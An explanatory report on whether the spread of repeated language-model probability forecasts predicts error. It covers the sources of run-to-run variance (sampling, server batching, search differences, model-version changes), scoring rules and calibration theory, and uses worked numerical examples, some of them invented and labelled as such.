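# Whether the Spread of a Language Model's Probability Estimates Carries Information

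## What a model's probability is and how its spread is measured

A large language model can answer a question about the future with a probability, such as a 30% chance that a bill passes. When asked the same question again, it often gives a different number. The spread of these numbers is how far apart they are. If the size of the spread carries information, it is useful to people who build or buy AI forecasts. A wide spread might indicate that an event is hard to predict or that a forecast will turn out badly wrong, but it might also be noise.

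In spring 2025, the forecasting website Metaculus ran a tournament for AI systems. One question was whether the reference site WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 1. President Trump had ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed that January. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports five runs on this question by a forecasting program built around Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The five probabilities had a mean of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.20. One run gave 0.28, and the other four averaged about 0.64. WorldAtlas did not make the change in time, so 0.28 was the most accurate of the five forecasts.

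Murphy prints the history of that run. The estimate started at 0.50, before any research, and fell to 0.05 after a first search showed that attempts to rename places usually fail. It jumped to 0.65 when the model found the executive order and the news that Google Maps had changed its label, and it stayed there through seven steps of inconclusive searching. At the last step, the model combined two details it already had, that the site's maps looked like old static images and that someone would have to edit them by hand, and submitted 0.28. No new search result caused the drop, and the other four runs did not take this consideration into account.

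### How a model comes to write a probability

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling routine converts the scores into chances and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its chance at temperature *T* is exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens.

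Suppose the model has written "I estimate a" and has only two possible continuations at temperature 1, "60" with a chance of 0.6 and "70" with a chance of 0.4. The forecast will be 70% about four times in ten. At temperature 0.5 the chances become 0.69 and 0.31, and as the temperature approaches zero, the chance of "60" approaches 1. A model that reasons at length before answering makes thousands of these draws first, and a different word early on can change the rest of the reasoning.

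In this example, 0.6 is the chance of writing a certain token, while 60% is a stated probability, a claim in the text about the world. Forecasting research mostly uses stated probabilities. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice, in which a model that writes "I estimate a 20% chance" has forecast 0.2.

Serious forecasting systems add a scaffold, a program around the model that makes it search, reason in steps and then give a probability. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) asked FutureSearch's commercial system how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. After two minutes, the system had started three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes and $8 in credits, it returned 7%, with 212 sources. A rival product from Preseen gave 8.8%.

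A scaffold improves the forecasts and gives them more ways to differ. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater in which several agents research the same question independently. Each agent chooses its next search based on the results of its previous one, so their research can diverge widely. Alur and colleagues attribute the instability of single runs to missed facts, reliance on a wrong base rate (the frequency of similar events in the past), and randomness in the model's output.

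Run-to-run variance is how much a model's answers differ when the same prompt is run repeatedly with the same tools. Prompt-to-prompt variance is how much its answers differ across different wordings of the same question. The gap between 7% and 8.8% comes from two different systems, so it is neither kind of variance.

### Scoring a forecast, and the kinds of uncertainty

Testing whether spread goes with error requires a measure of error. This is usually the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and someone who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25. On the WorldAtlas question, the run at 0.28 scored 0.08. The mean forecast, 0.57, scored 0.32, which is worse than a forecast of 0.5 would have scored.

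Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of 100 events and 70 of them happen, the calibration at that level is perfect; if 55 happen, it is off by 15 points. Good calibration does not require much skill. The tournament set that Murphy used has 113 questions, of which 25 resolved yes. A forecaster who gave 22% to every question would have been almost perfectly calibrated without distinguishing those 25 from the rest.

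AUROC measures how well a confidence measure separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a random correct answer ranks above a random wrong one. If two correct answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have 0.7 and 0.3, the correct answer ranks higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5 on average. For forecasts, the same calculation can compare the probabilities given to events that happened with those given to events that did not. Spread can also replace confidence, with a narrower spread counting as higher confidence.

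Uncertainty is epistemic if more knowledge would remove it, and aleatoric if it would remain because the event depends on chance. If someone will toss a fair coin tomorrow, the probability of heads is 50%, and no research will change that estimate. A coin already lying under a cup also gets 50%, but looking at it changes the estimate to 0 or 100%. Dai and colleagues point out that a mathematics problem involves no chance, so a perfect system would answer it with confidence 1.0, whereas real-world events carry some randomness that no forecaster can remove. Most questions involve both kinds of uncertainty. For example, a forecaster could have found out in advance whether WorldAtlas used static map images, but whether an editor would replace them by July was partly luck.

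Dai and colleagues represent the mix as a distribution over the event's probability, whose mean is the forecast and whose width is the epistemic part. Two of their examples, Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2), both have a mean of 0.6, but their standard deviations are about 0.07 and 0.20. They get the width by training a small model on records of human forecasts, including how much those forecasts varied, rather than from repeated runs. The spread of repeated runs is not guaranteed to match this width, since a model can return the same mistaken number five times.

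### Spread on two scales

For *K* runs with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p<sub>K</sub>* and mean *p̄*, the spread is the standard deviation:

*s* = √[ ((*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p̄*)² + … + (*p<sub>K</sub>* − *p̄*)²) / *K* ]

Some researchers divide by *K* − 1 instead. With five runs, this raises the spread by 12%, for example from 0.20 to 0.22, which can matter when comparing small studies.

Meteorologists also use the standard deviation to measure spread. They run a weather model many times with slight variations and compare the standard deviation of the results with the typical size of the forecast's errors. *Improving Ensemble CAPE Forecasts with a Diffusion Model Incorporating Aerosol Information* (2026), a study of forecasts of the energy available to thunderstorms, divides the spread by the error to get a "spread-skill ratio". A ratio near 1 means that the spread is about as large as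 the errors. This comparison does not apply directly to yes-or-no events. A temperature forecast can be off by any amount, but a forecast of 0.6 for a yes-or-no event is always off by 0.4 or 0.6, even when 0.6 was exactly the right probability.

Spread can also be measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), instead of in probabilities. Log-odds stretch out the probabilities near 0 and 1, so 0.50 becomes 0, 0.90 becomes 2.2 and 0.99 becomes 4.6. Here are two invented questions with three runs each.

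| | Runs | Spread in probability | Runs in log-odds | Spread in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 | 0.082 | −0.41, 0, 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Question B | 0.01, 0.03, 0.09 | 0.034 | −4.60, −3.48, −2.31 | 0.93 |

A has more than twice the spread of B on the probability scale, but B has nearly three times the spread of A in log-odds. This happens because a small change in *p* changes the log-odds by 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) times as much, a factor of 4 at 0.50 and about 34 at 0.03. Ranking questions from "most agreed" to "least agreed" can therefore give a different order on each scale, even with the same runs.

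The right scale depends on the consequences of errors. If the event in question B does not happen, the runs at 0.01 and 0.09 both have Brier scores under 0.01, so the difference between them hardly matters by that measure. But for an insurer who has to price the risk, one probability is nine times the other. Logarithmic scores also treat such differences as important. Murphy notes that Metaculus's log-based score penalizes wrong forecasts near 0 and 1 more severely than the Brier score does.

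A run that returns exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, so some limit is necessary. Murphy's program raises any submitted forecast below 0.02 to 0.02 and lowers any above 0.98 to 0.98. Applying that rule to question B reduces its spread in log-odds from 0.93 to 0.67, though the model's output is the same.

### AI forecasters against people

Whether the spread carries information became a practical question in 2026, when AI forecasts got close to the best human ones and companies were already selling them. Someone who buys a single estimate of 7% cannot see whether a second run would have given 3% or 15%. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy. For the leading system, from Cassi AI,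 the test of equal accuracy gave p = 0.41. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, reported that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus had beaten a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935), down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen among the AI forecasting companies and puts general-purpose models only about six months behind specialized ones. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares probabilities from all three companies with those of human experts.

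"Near parity" seems a fair description of how language models compare with the best human forecasters. The institute, however, last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has relied since then on a statistical extrapolation, which it admits grows less reliable over time. This is the main objection in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, though Good Judgment has an interest, since it sells superforecasters' work. The Metaculus results do not depend on an old human baseline. Failing to find a difference does not prove equality, but for spring 2026 Metaculus gave the bots' score against the professionals as −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, which excludes a gap like the one in 2025. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer. De Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best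 people, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* now thinks they are close, while comparing tournament placings to exhibition matches.

### Three questions about spread

To test whether spread goes with error, one can take many resolved questions and check whether those with more scattered runs have worse Brier scores. They may not. For example, five runs might all return 0.50 on whether a share price will rise, because the event is close to a coin toss. Their spread would be zero, but each would have a Brier score of 0.25.

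Spread may predict error only because it tracks the mean forecast or the difficulty of the question. Murphy's example of an easy question is whether a vaccine for sepsis will exist by next month. Runs on it should cluster near zero and score almost perfectly. Runs on a close election have more room to scatter and will score worse in any case. Across a mix of such questions, spread will correlate with error, but so will the mean forecast, which is near 0 for the vaccine and near 0.5 for the election and can be computed from the same runs. In an analysis of almost 24,000 runs, Murphy attributes 62% of the variation in scores to the question and under 3% to the forecasting method, so any measure that tracks difficulty will look informative unless the analysis controls for difficulty.

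Averaging several runs already improves a forecast, but it doesn't use the size of the spread. Alur and colleagues give the extreme case, in which a forecaster who always answers 50% does better on average, whatever the outcome, than one who answers 100% or 0% at random. For spread to be useful beyond that, its size has to change the forecast. One natural rule is to move the mean towards 0.5 when the runs disagree. On the WorldAtlas question, moving it all the way to 0.5 would have improved the Brier score from 0.32 to 0.25. The run at 0.28 scored 0.08, but the standard deviation of 0.20 doesn't indicate that this was the run to use.

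## Where the variance comes from and how large it is

The five runs on the WorldAtlas question used the same model, prompt and tools, yet their forecasts had a spread of 0.20. Runs can differ because the model draws tokens at random, rounding errors change its arithmetic, its searches turn up different evidence, or the provider has replaced the model. Only some of these causes can reflect doubt about the event.

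### Random draws of tokens

A pseudo-random number generator supplies the draws. Fixing its seed (its starting number) removes this source of randomness but not differences in the arithmetic, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

The variation from randomly sampling tokens could plausibly reflect doubt. Suppose a model has read the evidence and gives the tokens "20", "30" and "40" chances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Its estimates over repeated runs will then have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Those chances may reflect how loosely the evidence fixes the probability, but they may also come from patterns in the training text, such as a preference for round numbers.

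The size of the spread also depends on the temperature. In the earlier example, where "60" had a chance of 0.6 and "70" a chance of 0.4, the spread is 4.9 points at temperature 1 and zero at temperature zero, although the event is equally uncertain in both cases. Spreads from two systems are therefore hard to compare unless the temperatures match, and users cannot always match them. For example, *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) tested four models as forecasters of cancer trials, and the interface for one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, did not accept a temperature setting.

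### Rounding errors and server load

Identical requests often give different answers even at temperature zero, where a model always takes the token with the highest score. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. Adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting first and then adding gives 0.1.

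A common explanation is that graphics chips run many calculations in parallel and add up the results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* rejects this as the main cause. The lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on such a chip and got exactly the same result every time. It blames batching instead, which works as follows:

1. A server collects requests that arrive at about the same time and processes them together as a batch.
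2. When the batch is large, each core of the chip can add up all the numbers for one request by itself.
3. When the batch is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits one request's sum among several cores and then combines the partial sums.
4. The additions now happen in a different order, and the last digits of the token scores change.

The server would give the same answers if the same set of requests arrived again, but a user controls only one of those requests, and the load from other users varies. In the lab's test, according to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero gave 80 different completions. With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 were identical. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that model-serving programs have begun to adopt such software.

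*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that a change in the last digit of a token's score matters only when the two highest scores are nearly equal. The top token can then change, and the model continues from a different word. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in models that reason at length, small differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought.

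*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) measured the effect on token probabilities directly. It placed test questions in batches with other randomly chosen questions, ran each setup 50 times on small open models, and compared the runs up to the first token that differed. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The large changes occurred at probabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.9. This is because a small change *d* in a token's score changes its probability *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)*d*, which is 0.25*d* at *p* = 0.5 but only about 0.01*d* at *p* = 0.99.

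Fu and colleagues expect rounding to affect text at higher temperatures too. But its effect on the spread of forecasts should be small compared with that of the random draw. If a model answers either "60" or "70" and rounding moves the chance of "60" from 0.60 to 0.62, the spread falls from 4.90 to 4.85 points.

Rounding noise comes entirely from the system running the model, since it depends on how many other people are using the server. It can change the output where two tokens were already nearly tied. A near-tie between "20" and "40" could reflect doubt about the event, but one between "likely" and "probably" would not, even though it can change the rest of the reasoning just as much. A forecast that changes between runs at temperature zero is therefore weak evidence that the event is hard to predict.

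### Different searches and different reasoning

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuditForecast, a scaffold that shows how an agent's runs diverge. The model first calculates a base probability with a standard quantitative method, where one exists. It then lists further considerations, gives each a multiplier, and applies the multipliers to the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*).

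One question was whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on May 19, 2026. The model started from an overnight price of $296.71 and a typical daily movement of 1.53%, which gave a base probability of 23.6%. It lowered this to 19% after considering weak stock futures, earlier failures to stay above $300, and good company results. The shares did not close above $300.

The starting numbers matter a good deal here. The model had blended two estimates of daily movement, one from past prices and one from option prices. The first alone would have given a base probability of about 22.6%, and the second about 24.4%. Using the previous day's closing price of $297.84 would have given about 32%. A run that used the older price would have started 8 points higher, even with the same formula.

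Cao and colleagues found this pattern across questions about share prices. The model used the same type of formula in 91.8% of forecasts but took its estimate of price movements from different sources. The other factors it considered also varied. On April 22, for example, news about a ceasefire with Iran was a dominant driver of the stock market and often appeared in the model's search summaries, but only about half of the forecasts for that day included it as a factor.

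Such differences can reflect real uncertainty. When evidence is scarce or contradictory, runs are more likely to find different parts of it, and a wide spread may then mean that more research would help. But an overnight share price is easy to find, so if some runs miss it, the spread mainly measures how reliably the program finds and uses available facts.

Murphy directly tested how much the program matters. His forecaster keeps a belief record, a structured note that the model updates at each step with its current probability, its confidence, the evidence on each side and the open questions. He compared this forecaster with a version that kept the full search history but no belief record. On questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, the record cut the average spread of five runs from 0.094 to 0.030 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 0.105 to 0.032 with Gemini 3 Flash. The spread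 rose slightly with GPT-5.4.

The questions were the same in both versions, so the events were no more predictable. About two-thirds of the original spread with the Gemini models came from how the program handled its evidence. Murphy does not know why GPT-5.4 behaved differently. He suggests that the record may steady the model's reasoning or help it write better search queries, but his setup could not separate the two.

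### Changes of model version

A provider can also change the model while keeping its name. In October 2026, Fezzi requested Gemini 3.5 Flash and received answers from Gemini 3.6 Flash, which Google had begun serving under the old name. The AUROC for telling completed trials from stopped ones was 0.868, up from 0.815 in answers collected days earlier. Fezzi had also improved the prompts and the program that read the answers, but the other three models gained at most 0.018, so the new model probably accounts for most of the rise.

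In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to predict how optimistic individual chief financial officers would say they were about the US economy. They, too, warn that "gpt-5.4" is an alias and that the provider can change the version behind it without notice. As a check, they repeated the work with Gemma 4, an open model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) stay fixed. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time, and provides a "system fingerprint" to help users track changes.

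A change in model version carries no information about the event. Five runs made in the same minute will rarely reveal such a change, but it can mislead someone who follows a forecast over time. If the estimate was 30% last month and is 40% today, the cause could be news or a new model. Rerunning the old version would show which, if the provider still offers it.

### Splitting the variance into parts

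To find out how much each source contributes, researchers can ask several questions in several wordings and repeat each combination. Each forecast is then a sum:

*p<sub>qwr</sub>* = *m* + *a<sub>q</sub>* + *b<sub>w</sub>* + *c<sub>qw</sub>* + *e<sub>qwr</sub>*

Here *m* is the overall mean, *a<sub>q</sub>* is how far question *q* lies from it, and *b<sub>w</sub>* is the average effect of wording *w*. The term *c<sub>qw</sub>* is the extra effect of that wording on that particular question, and *e<sub>qwr</sub>* is the deviation of run *r*. With equal numbers of runs in each combination, the variances (squared standard deviations) add up:

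*V*<sub>total</sub> = *V*<sub>question</sub> + *V*<sub>prompt</sub> + *V*<sub>residual</sub> + *V*<sub>run</sub>

An invented example with two questions, two prompts and two runs of each shows why all four parts are necessary.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.18, 0.22 | 0.28, 0.32 |
| Question 2 | 0.68, 0.72 | 0.58, 0.62 |

The total variance is 0.0429. Differences between the questions account for 0.0400 of it, and differences between runs for 0.0004. The prompt component is zero because both prompts average 0.45. But changing the prompt moves the estimate for each question by 10 percentage points, up for one and down for the other. That effect appears in the residual, which is 0.0025. A study that reported only the average effect of wording would miss it.

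| Design | Parts it can estimate |
|---|---|
| Many questions, one prompt, one run | Only the total |
| Many questions, one prompt, several runs | Run; also question, mixed with any effects of that prompt on particular questions |
| Many questions, several prompts, one run of each | Question and prompt; run and residual stay mixed |
| Many questions, several prompts, several runs of each | All four |

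Graham and colleagues ran the same prompt three times for each of 6,075 survey answers. About 96% of the variance in the predictions lay between survey observations, and about 4% lay between identical calls. These percentages depend on how varied the observations are as well as on how stable the model is. If the executives' predicted scores had differed from each other by only a third as much, the same noise between calls would have left 72% of the variance between observations.

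When an executive had answered earlier surveys, the prompt included those answers and the model's own previous predictions, which also helped to reduce the variation between calls. A forecaster facing a new event has no such record to use.

Murphy's breakdown by question and method covers the variance in scores rather than in probabilities. It does not isolate run-to-run variance, because the 35% that neither factor explains combines differences between runs with the tendency of some methods to do better on particular questions.

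### Measured run-to-run variance

The table gives spreads in percentage points, with the number of runs on which each rests.

| Source | What the model estimated | Runs | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graham and colleagues | 6,075 survey answers on a 0–100 scale, GPT-5.4 | 3 | Mean 2.2 |
| Fezzi | Completion of 150 cancer trials, four models | 6 | Median 1.8 to 2.2 |
| Cao and colleagues | 50 Polymarket events, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 5 | Mean 4.1 and 3.9 |
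| Murphy, with belief record | 200 market questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 5 | Mean 3.0 and 3.2 |
| Murphy, without it | The same | 5 | Mean 9.4 and 10.5 |

The survey figure comes from predictions of a person's answers, so it is only a rough guide to event forecasts. Fezzi's models read a fixed description of each trial, while Cao's and Murphy's programs searched for evidence. The larger spreads in the last two studies are consistent with searching adding variance, but the questions and models also differed.

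Fezzi requested a temperature of zero from Gemini, but the median spread was still about 2 points. If Google's system applied the setting, rounding and other serving effects can produce roughly this much spread without any random draws.

Averages and medians can hide very uneven behavior. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave the same forecast in all six runs on 43% of Fezzi's trials, but on 21% its forecast jumped between 0 and 100. Five forecasts of 0 and one of 100 give a spread of 37 points. DeepSeek's median was still close to that of the other models. Its AUROC ranged from 0.723 to 0.798 across the six runs, compared with 0.928 to 0.945 for Claude, so a comparison based on one run of DeepSeek could easily be misleading.

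Cao and colleagues found less extreme variation. The spread was below 10 points for 94% to 96% of their questions, or all but two or three in 50. They also grouped considerations that recurred across runs in different wording. For GPT-5.4, the runs agreed in 86% of these groups on whether the consideration made the event more or less likely. In the rest, the model treated the same fact as a reason for yes in some runs and for no in others.

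### Bias, information and noise

A small spread is desirable if it means that the model is using its evidence better. In Murphy's experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the belief record reduced the spread and also lowered the Brier score of the five-run mean on market questions from about 0.045 to 0.025. The smaller spread explains only part of this improvement. It would account for under 0.002 if every question had the average spread, and for at most about 0.012 if the spread were distributed as unevenly as possible across questions. The rest must have come from runs that were closer to the truth on average.

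In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) studied the question more generally by splitting forecast error into three parts. Bias is a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low overall. Information is variation in forecasts that correlates with outcomes, such as higher probabilities for events that later happen. Noise is variation unrelated to outcomes.

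Noise in this sense is broader than run-to-run variance. Suppose a model always overrates the chances of peace talks that officials call "serious". It may give the same inflated number in every run, but the unwarranted differences between its forecasts across a set of questions still count as noise.

The researchers trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events with known outcomes. For each question the model wrote eight forecasts, and training made the forecasts that scored above the average of the eight more likely. The researchers repeated this with five "proper" scoring rules, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its actual probability estimate. The rules differ in which errors they penalize most. Beta(8,8), for instance, gives most weight to probabilities near 0.5.

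They then collected five forecasts on each of 965 new questions. The table shows how much each part contributed to the improvement over the untrained model, as a percentage of that model's estimated Brier score. A negative number means the part got worse.

| Training rule | Less bias | Less noise | More information | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.165 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 | 0.165 |
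| Spherical | 6.4 | −0.4 | 2.2 | 0.168 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.168 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | −1.6 | 3.7 | 0.173 |

The untrained model scored 0.186. Most of the improvement came from reduced bias under every rule except Beta(8,8), where added information contributed almost as much. The log rule removed the most noise and added the least information, but the model trained on it ended with almost the same accuracy as the one trained on the Brier rule. Beta(8,8) increased the noise but added nearly as much information as the Brier rule.

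The three parts are estimates from a statistical model that assumes normally distributed signals behind the forecasts and outcomes. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so Turtel and colleagues also trained the log and Brier versions three times each. The average Brier scores were again close, at 0.165 and 0.166. The Brier rule still gave more information and the log rule less noise, and the estimated probability of each difference was above 99.9%.

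So less noise does not imply more information. Of the 965 events, 28.5% happened. A program that answered 28.5% every time would have no noise and no information, and its Brier score of 0.204 would be worse than the untrained model's. A developer who trains or adjusts a forecaster to give steadier answers needs to check that the answers still distinguish between events.

### How many runs are needed to measure spread

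The figures above are mostly averages over many questions. The spread on a single question is much harder to measure. For draws that roughly follow a normal distribution, Fu and colleagues give the standard error of an estimated standard deviation as about σ/√(2(*k* − 1)), where σ is the true value and *k* is the number of runs. The table applies this formula to a question whose true spread is 0.04. The last column shows the range that would contain 95% of the estimates if each were calculated with *k* − 1 in the denominator of the variance.

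| Runs | Relative error | Range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.006 to 0.077 |
| 5 | 35% | 0.014 to 0.067 |
| 10 | 24% | 0.022 to 0.058 |
| 50 | 10% | 0.032 to 0.048 |

With three runs, the measured spread for a typical question can be almost zero or about twice the true spread. Comparisons between questions are even less reliable. If two questions have the same true spread and each gets three runs, there is a 40% chance that one will have at least twice the measured spread of the other. With ten runs each, the chance falls to about 5%. If one question's true spread is twice the other's, three runs each will rank them in the wrong order one time in five.

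The spread is even harder to measure when forecasts jump between distant values. Suppose a model answers 0 90% of the time and 100 the other 10%. The true spread is 30 points, but five runs will all return 0 about 59% of the time, giving a measured spread of zero.

Averaging over questions removes much of this error, so the mean spread of 0.041 that Cao and colleagues report for 50 events is far more reliable than the spread for any one event. But testing whether spread correlates with forecast error requires the spreads of individual questions. When each comes from only three or five runs, measurement error weakens the observed correlation, so a real relationship can look small or absent.

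## What spread can and cannot say about a yes-or-no event

Suppose a program runs thousands of times on every question, so that its mean forecast *m* and spread *s* have almost no sampling error. Even then, knowing *s* as well as *m* might not help. That depends on how often the event happens among questions with the same mean and spread. Call this frequency *q*(*m*, *s*), or *q* for short.

### The expected score of a mean forecast

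If the event happens, a forecast of *m* has a Brier score of (1 − *m*)². If it does not, the score is *m*². In a group of questions where a share *q* of the events happen, the average score is therefore

*q*(1 − *m*)² + (1 − *q*)*m*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*m* − *q*)²

The term *q*(1 − *q*) is the score a forecaster would get by stating the group's true frequency, and (*m* − *q*)² is the added penalty for stating *m* instead. The spread *s* does not appear in the formula, so it can affect the expected score only if *q* changes with *s*. If *q* equals *m* at every spread, the expected score is *m*(1 − *m*) regardless of *s*.

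In an invented example, a model estimates the probability of two events five times each. Its estimates are 0.55, 0.58, 0.60, 0.62 and 0.65 for one event and 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.85 and 0.95 for the other. Both sets average 0.60, but their standard deviations are 0.03 and 0.28. If 60% of such events happen whether the estimates are narrowly or widely spread, the mean forecast has the same expected Brier score in both cases, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

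The meteorologists' comparison of spread with error does not carry over to yes-or-no events, because the frequency *q* of such an outcome determines its variance, *q*(1 − *q*). Two groups of days, by contrast, can have the same average temperature but different variances.

In *Can we trust our models?*, Hoarau (2026) proves a general version of this for any model that gives a distribution over probabilities. Hoarau calls such a model "epistemically calibrated" if, for every distribution it can produce, the events happen as often as that distribution's mean implies. If a model meets this condition, the spread gives no information about the outcome beyond what the mean already gives.

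The theorem does not show that any particular model meets the condition. Hoarau tested small classifiers rather than language models, and the results depended heavily on the data. Bayesian logistic regression met the condition almost perfectly on simple artificial data, but on photographs it ranked second to last among the methods suited to the test.

Hoarau also restates the condition in terms of variance, requiring the average squared distance between single predictions and the true frequency to equal *s*². This average is always *s*² + (*m* − *q*)², so the condition reduces to *q* = *m*. Despite its name, the condition does not test whether the spread is the right size. A calibrated program would still meet the condition if it added random noise to its runs without changing their mean.

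### When spread does carry information

The table shows three invented groups of questions, all with a mean forecast of 0.80.

| Group | Events that happen | Expected score of 0.80 | Expected score of the true frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow spread | 80% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Wide spread, mean too high | 60% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Wide spread, mean too low | 95% | 0.07 | 0.05 |

In the row with 60%, scattered runs indicate overconfidence, and lowering the forecast improves it. The row with 95% could arise if a few runs found a decisive document and the rest did not, so the average gave too little weight to the best-informed forecasts. A wide spread would then go with a smaller error. Both cases are mathematically possible, and only resolved questions can show which is more common for a given program.

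With few runs, there is reason to expect *q* to change with *s* even if the program's long-run mean is calibrated. Suppose the long-run means of many questions average 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and five runs on one question average 0.80. If the spread of those runs is 0.28, their average has a standard error of about 0.12 and is probably high partly by luck. The best linear estimate of the long-run mean is then about 0.72. If the spread is 0.03, the estimate stays at 0.80. Here the spread helps show how precise the five-run average is, and running the program more often would remove the imprecision.

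Spread can also carry information about the event without carrying information about the error. The expected score can be rewritten as *m*² + *q*(1 − 2*m*), which equals 0.25 at *m* = 0.5 whatever *q* is. Suppose that, among questions with a mean of 0.5, the event happened 70% of the time when the runs scattered and 50% of the time when they agreed. A forecaster could use this to make better forecasts, but a study comparing the two groups' Brier scores would find no difference.

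### The cost of relying on one run

The spread does affect the error of a single run. Write a run's error as its distance from the mean plus the mean's distance from the outcome *y*:

*p<sub>k</sub>* − *y* = (*p<sub>k</sub>* − *p̄*) + (*p̄* − *y*)

Squaring this gives the two squared distances plus 2(*p<sub>k</sub>* − *p̄*)(*p̄* − *y*). Averaged over the runs, that last product is zero, because deviations from a mean always cancel out. So

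average score of a single run = score of the mean forecast + *s*²

Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published this identity, called the ambiguity decomposition, in 1994. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to forecasts by language models. The identity holds for each outcome separately, as the two invented sets of runs show.

| | If the event happens | If it does not | Expected, at 60% |
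|---|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast, either set | 0.160 | 0.360 | 0.240 |
| Average single run, narrow set | 0.161 | 0.361 | 0.241 |
| Average single run, wide set | 0.237 | 0.437 | 0.317 |

On average, a single run scores 0.077 worse than the mean forecast in the wide set and 0.001 worse in the narrow set. On the WorldAtlas question, the mean forecast scored 0.32, and the five runs scored about 0.36 on average.

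A study that scores single runs and compares the scores with the spread will tend to find that the two rise together, even if the spread carries no information about the event. The extra error is the variance of the runs, which anyone can compute before the question resolves.

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, warn that people often wrongly cite the identity as the reason all combinations of models work. In this form, it holds only for squared error and a plain average. They derive versions for other scores, each with its own way of averaging. The version for a logarithmic score of a yes-or-no forecast averages the log-odds. For the wide set, averaging the log-odds improves on the average single run by 0.23 (in natural logarithms) whether or not the event happens. Averaging the probabilities improves on it by 0.14 if the event happens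 and 0.39 if it does not. Aitchison and colleagues average probabilities and use a logarithmic score, so the gain in their experiments depends on both the outcomes and the disagreement.

### Why spread and error rise together anyway

A calibrated forecast with mean *m* has an expected score of *m*(1 − *m*), which is 0.25 at a mean of 0.50 and 0.0475 at 0.05. Spread tends to follow the same curve, partly because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1. If five runs average 0.05, none of them can be above 0.25. In general, the spread cannot exceed the square root of *m*(1 − *m*), which is 0.50 at a mean of 0.50 and 0.22 at 0.05.

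Typical spreads are far below that ceiling, but they can vary with the mean in a similar way. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events. Half the pairs concerned the weather in England on a random day in 2025, and the rest concerned developments such as Greece leaving the European Union. The researchers asked about single events and combinations, such as both happening, and submitted each prompt five times at temperature 1. For all four models, variance plotted against the mean formed an inverted U, highest at middling probabilities and lowest near 0 and 1. People's repeated judgments show the same pattern.

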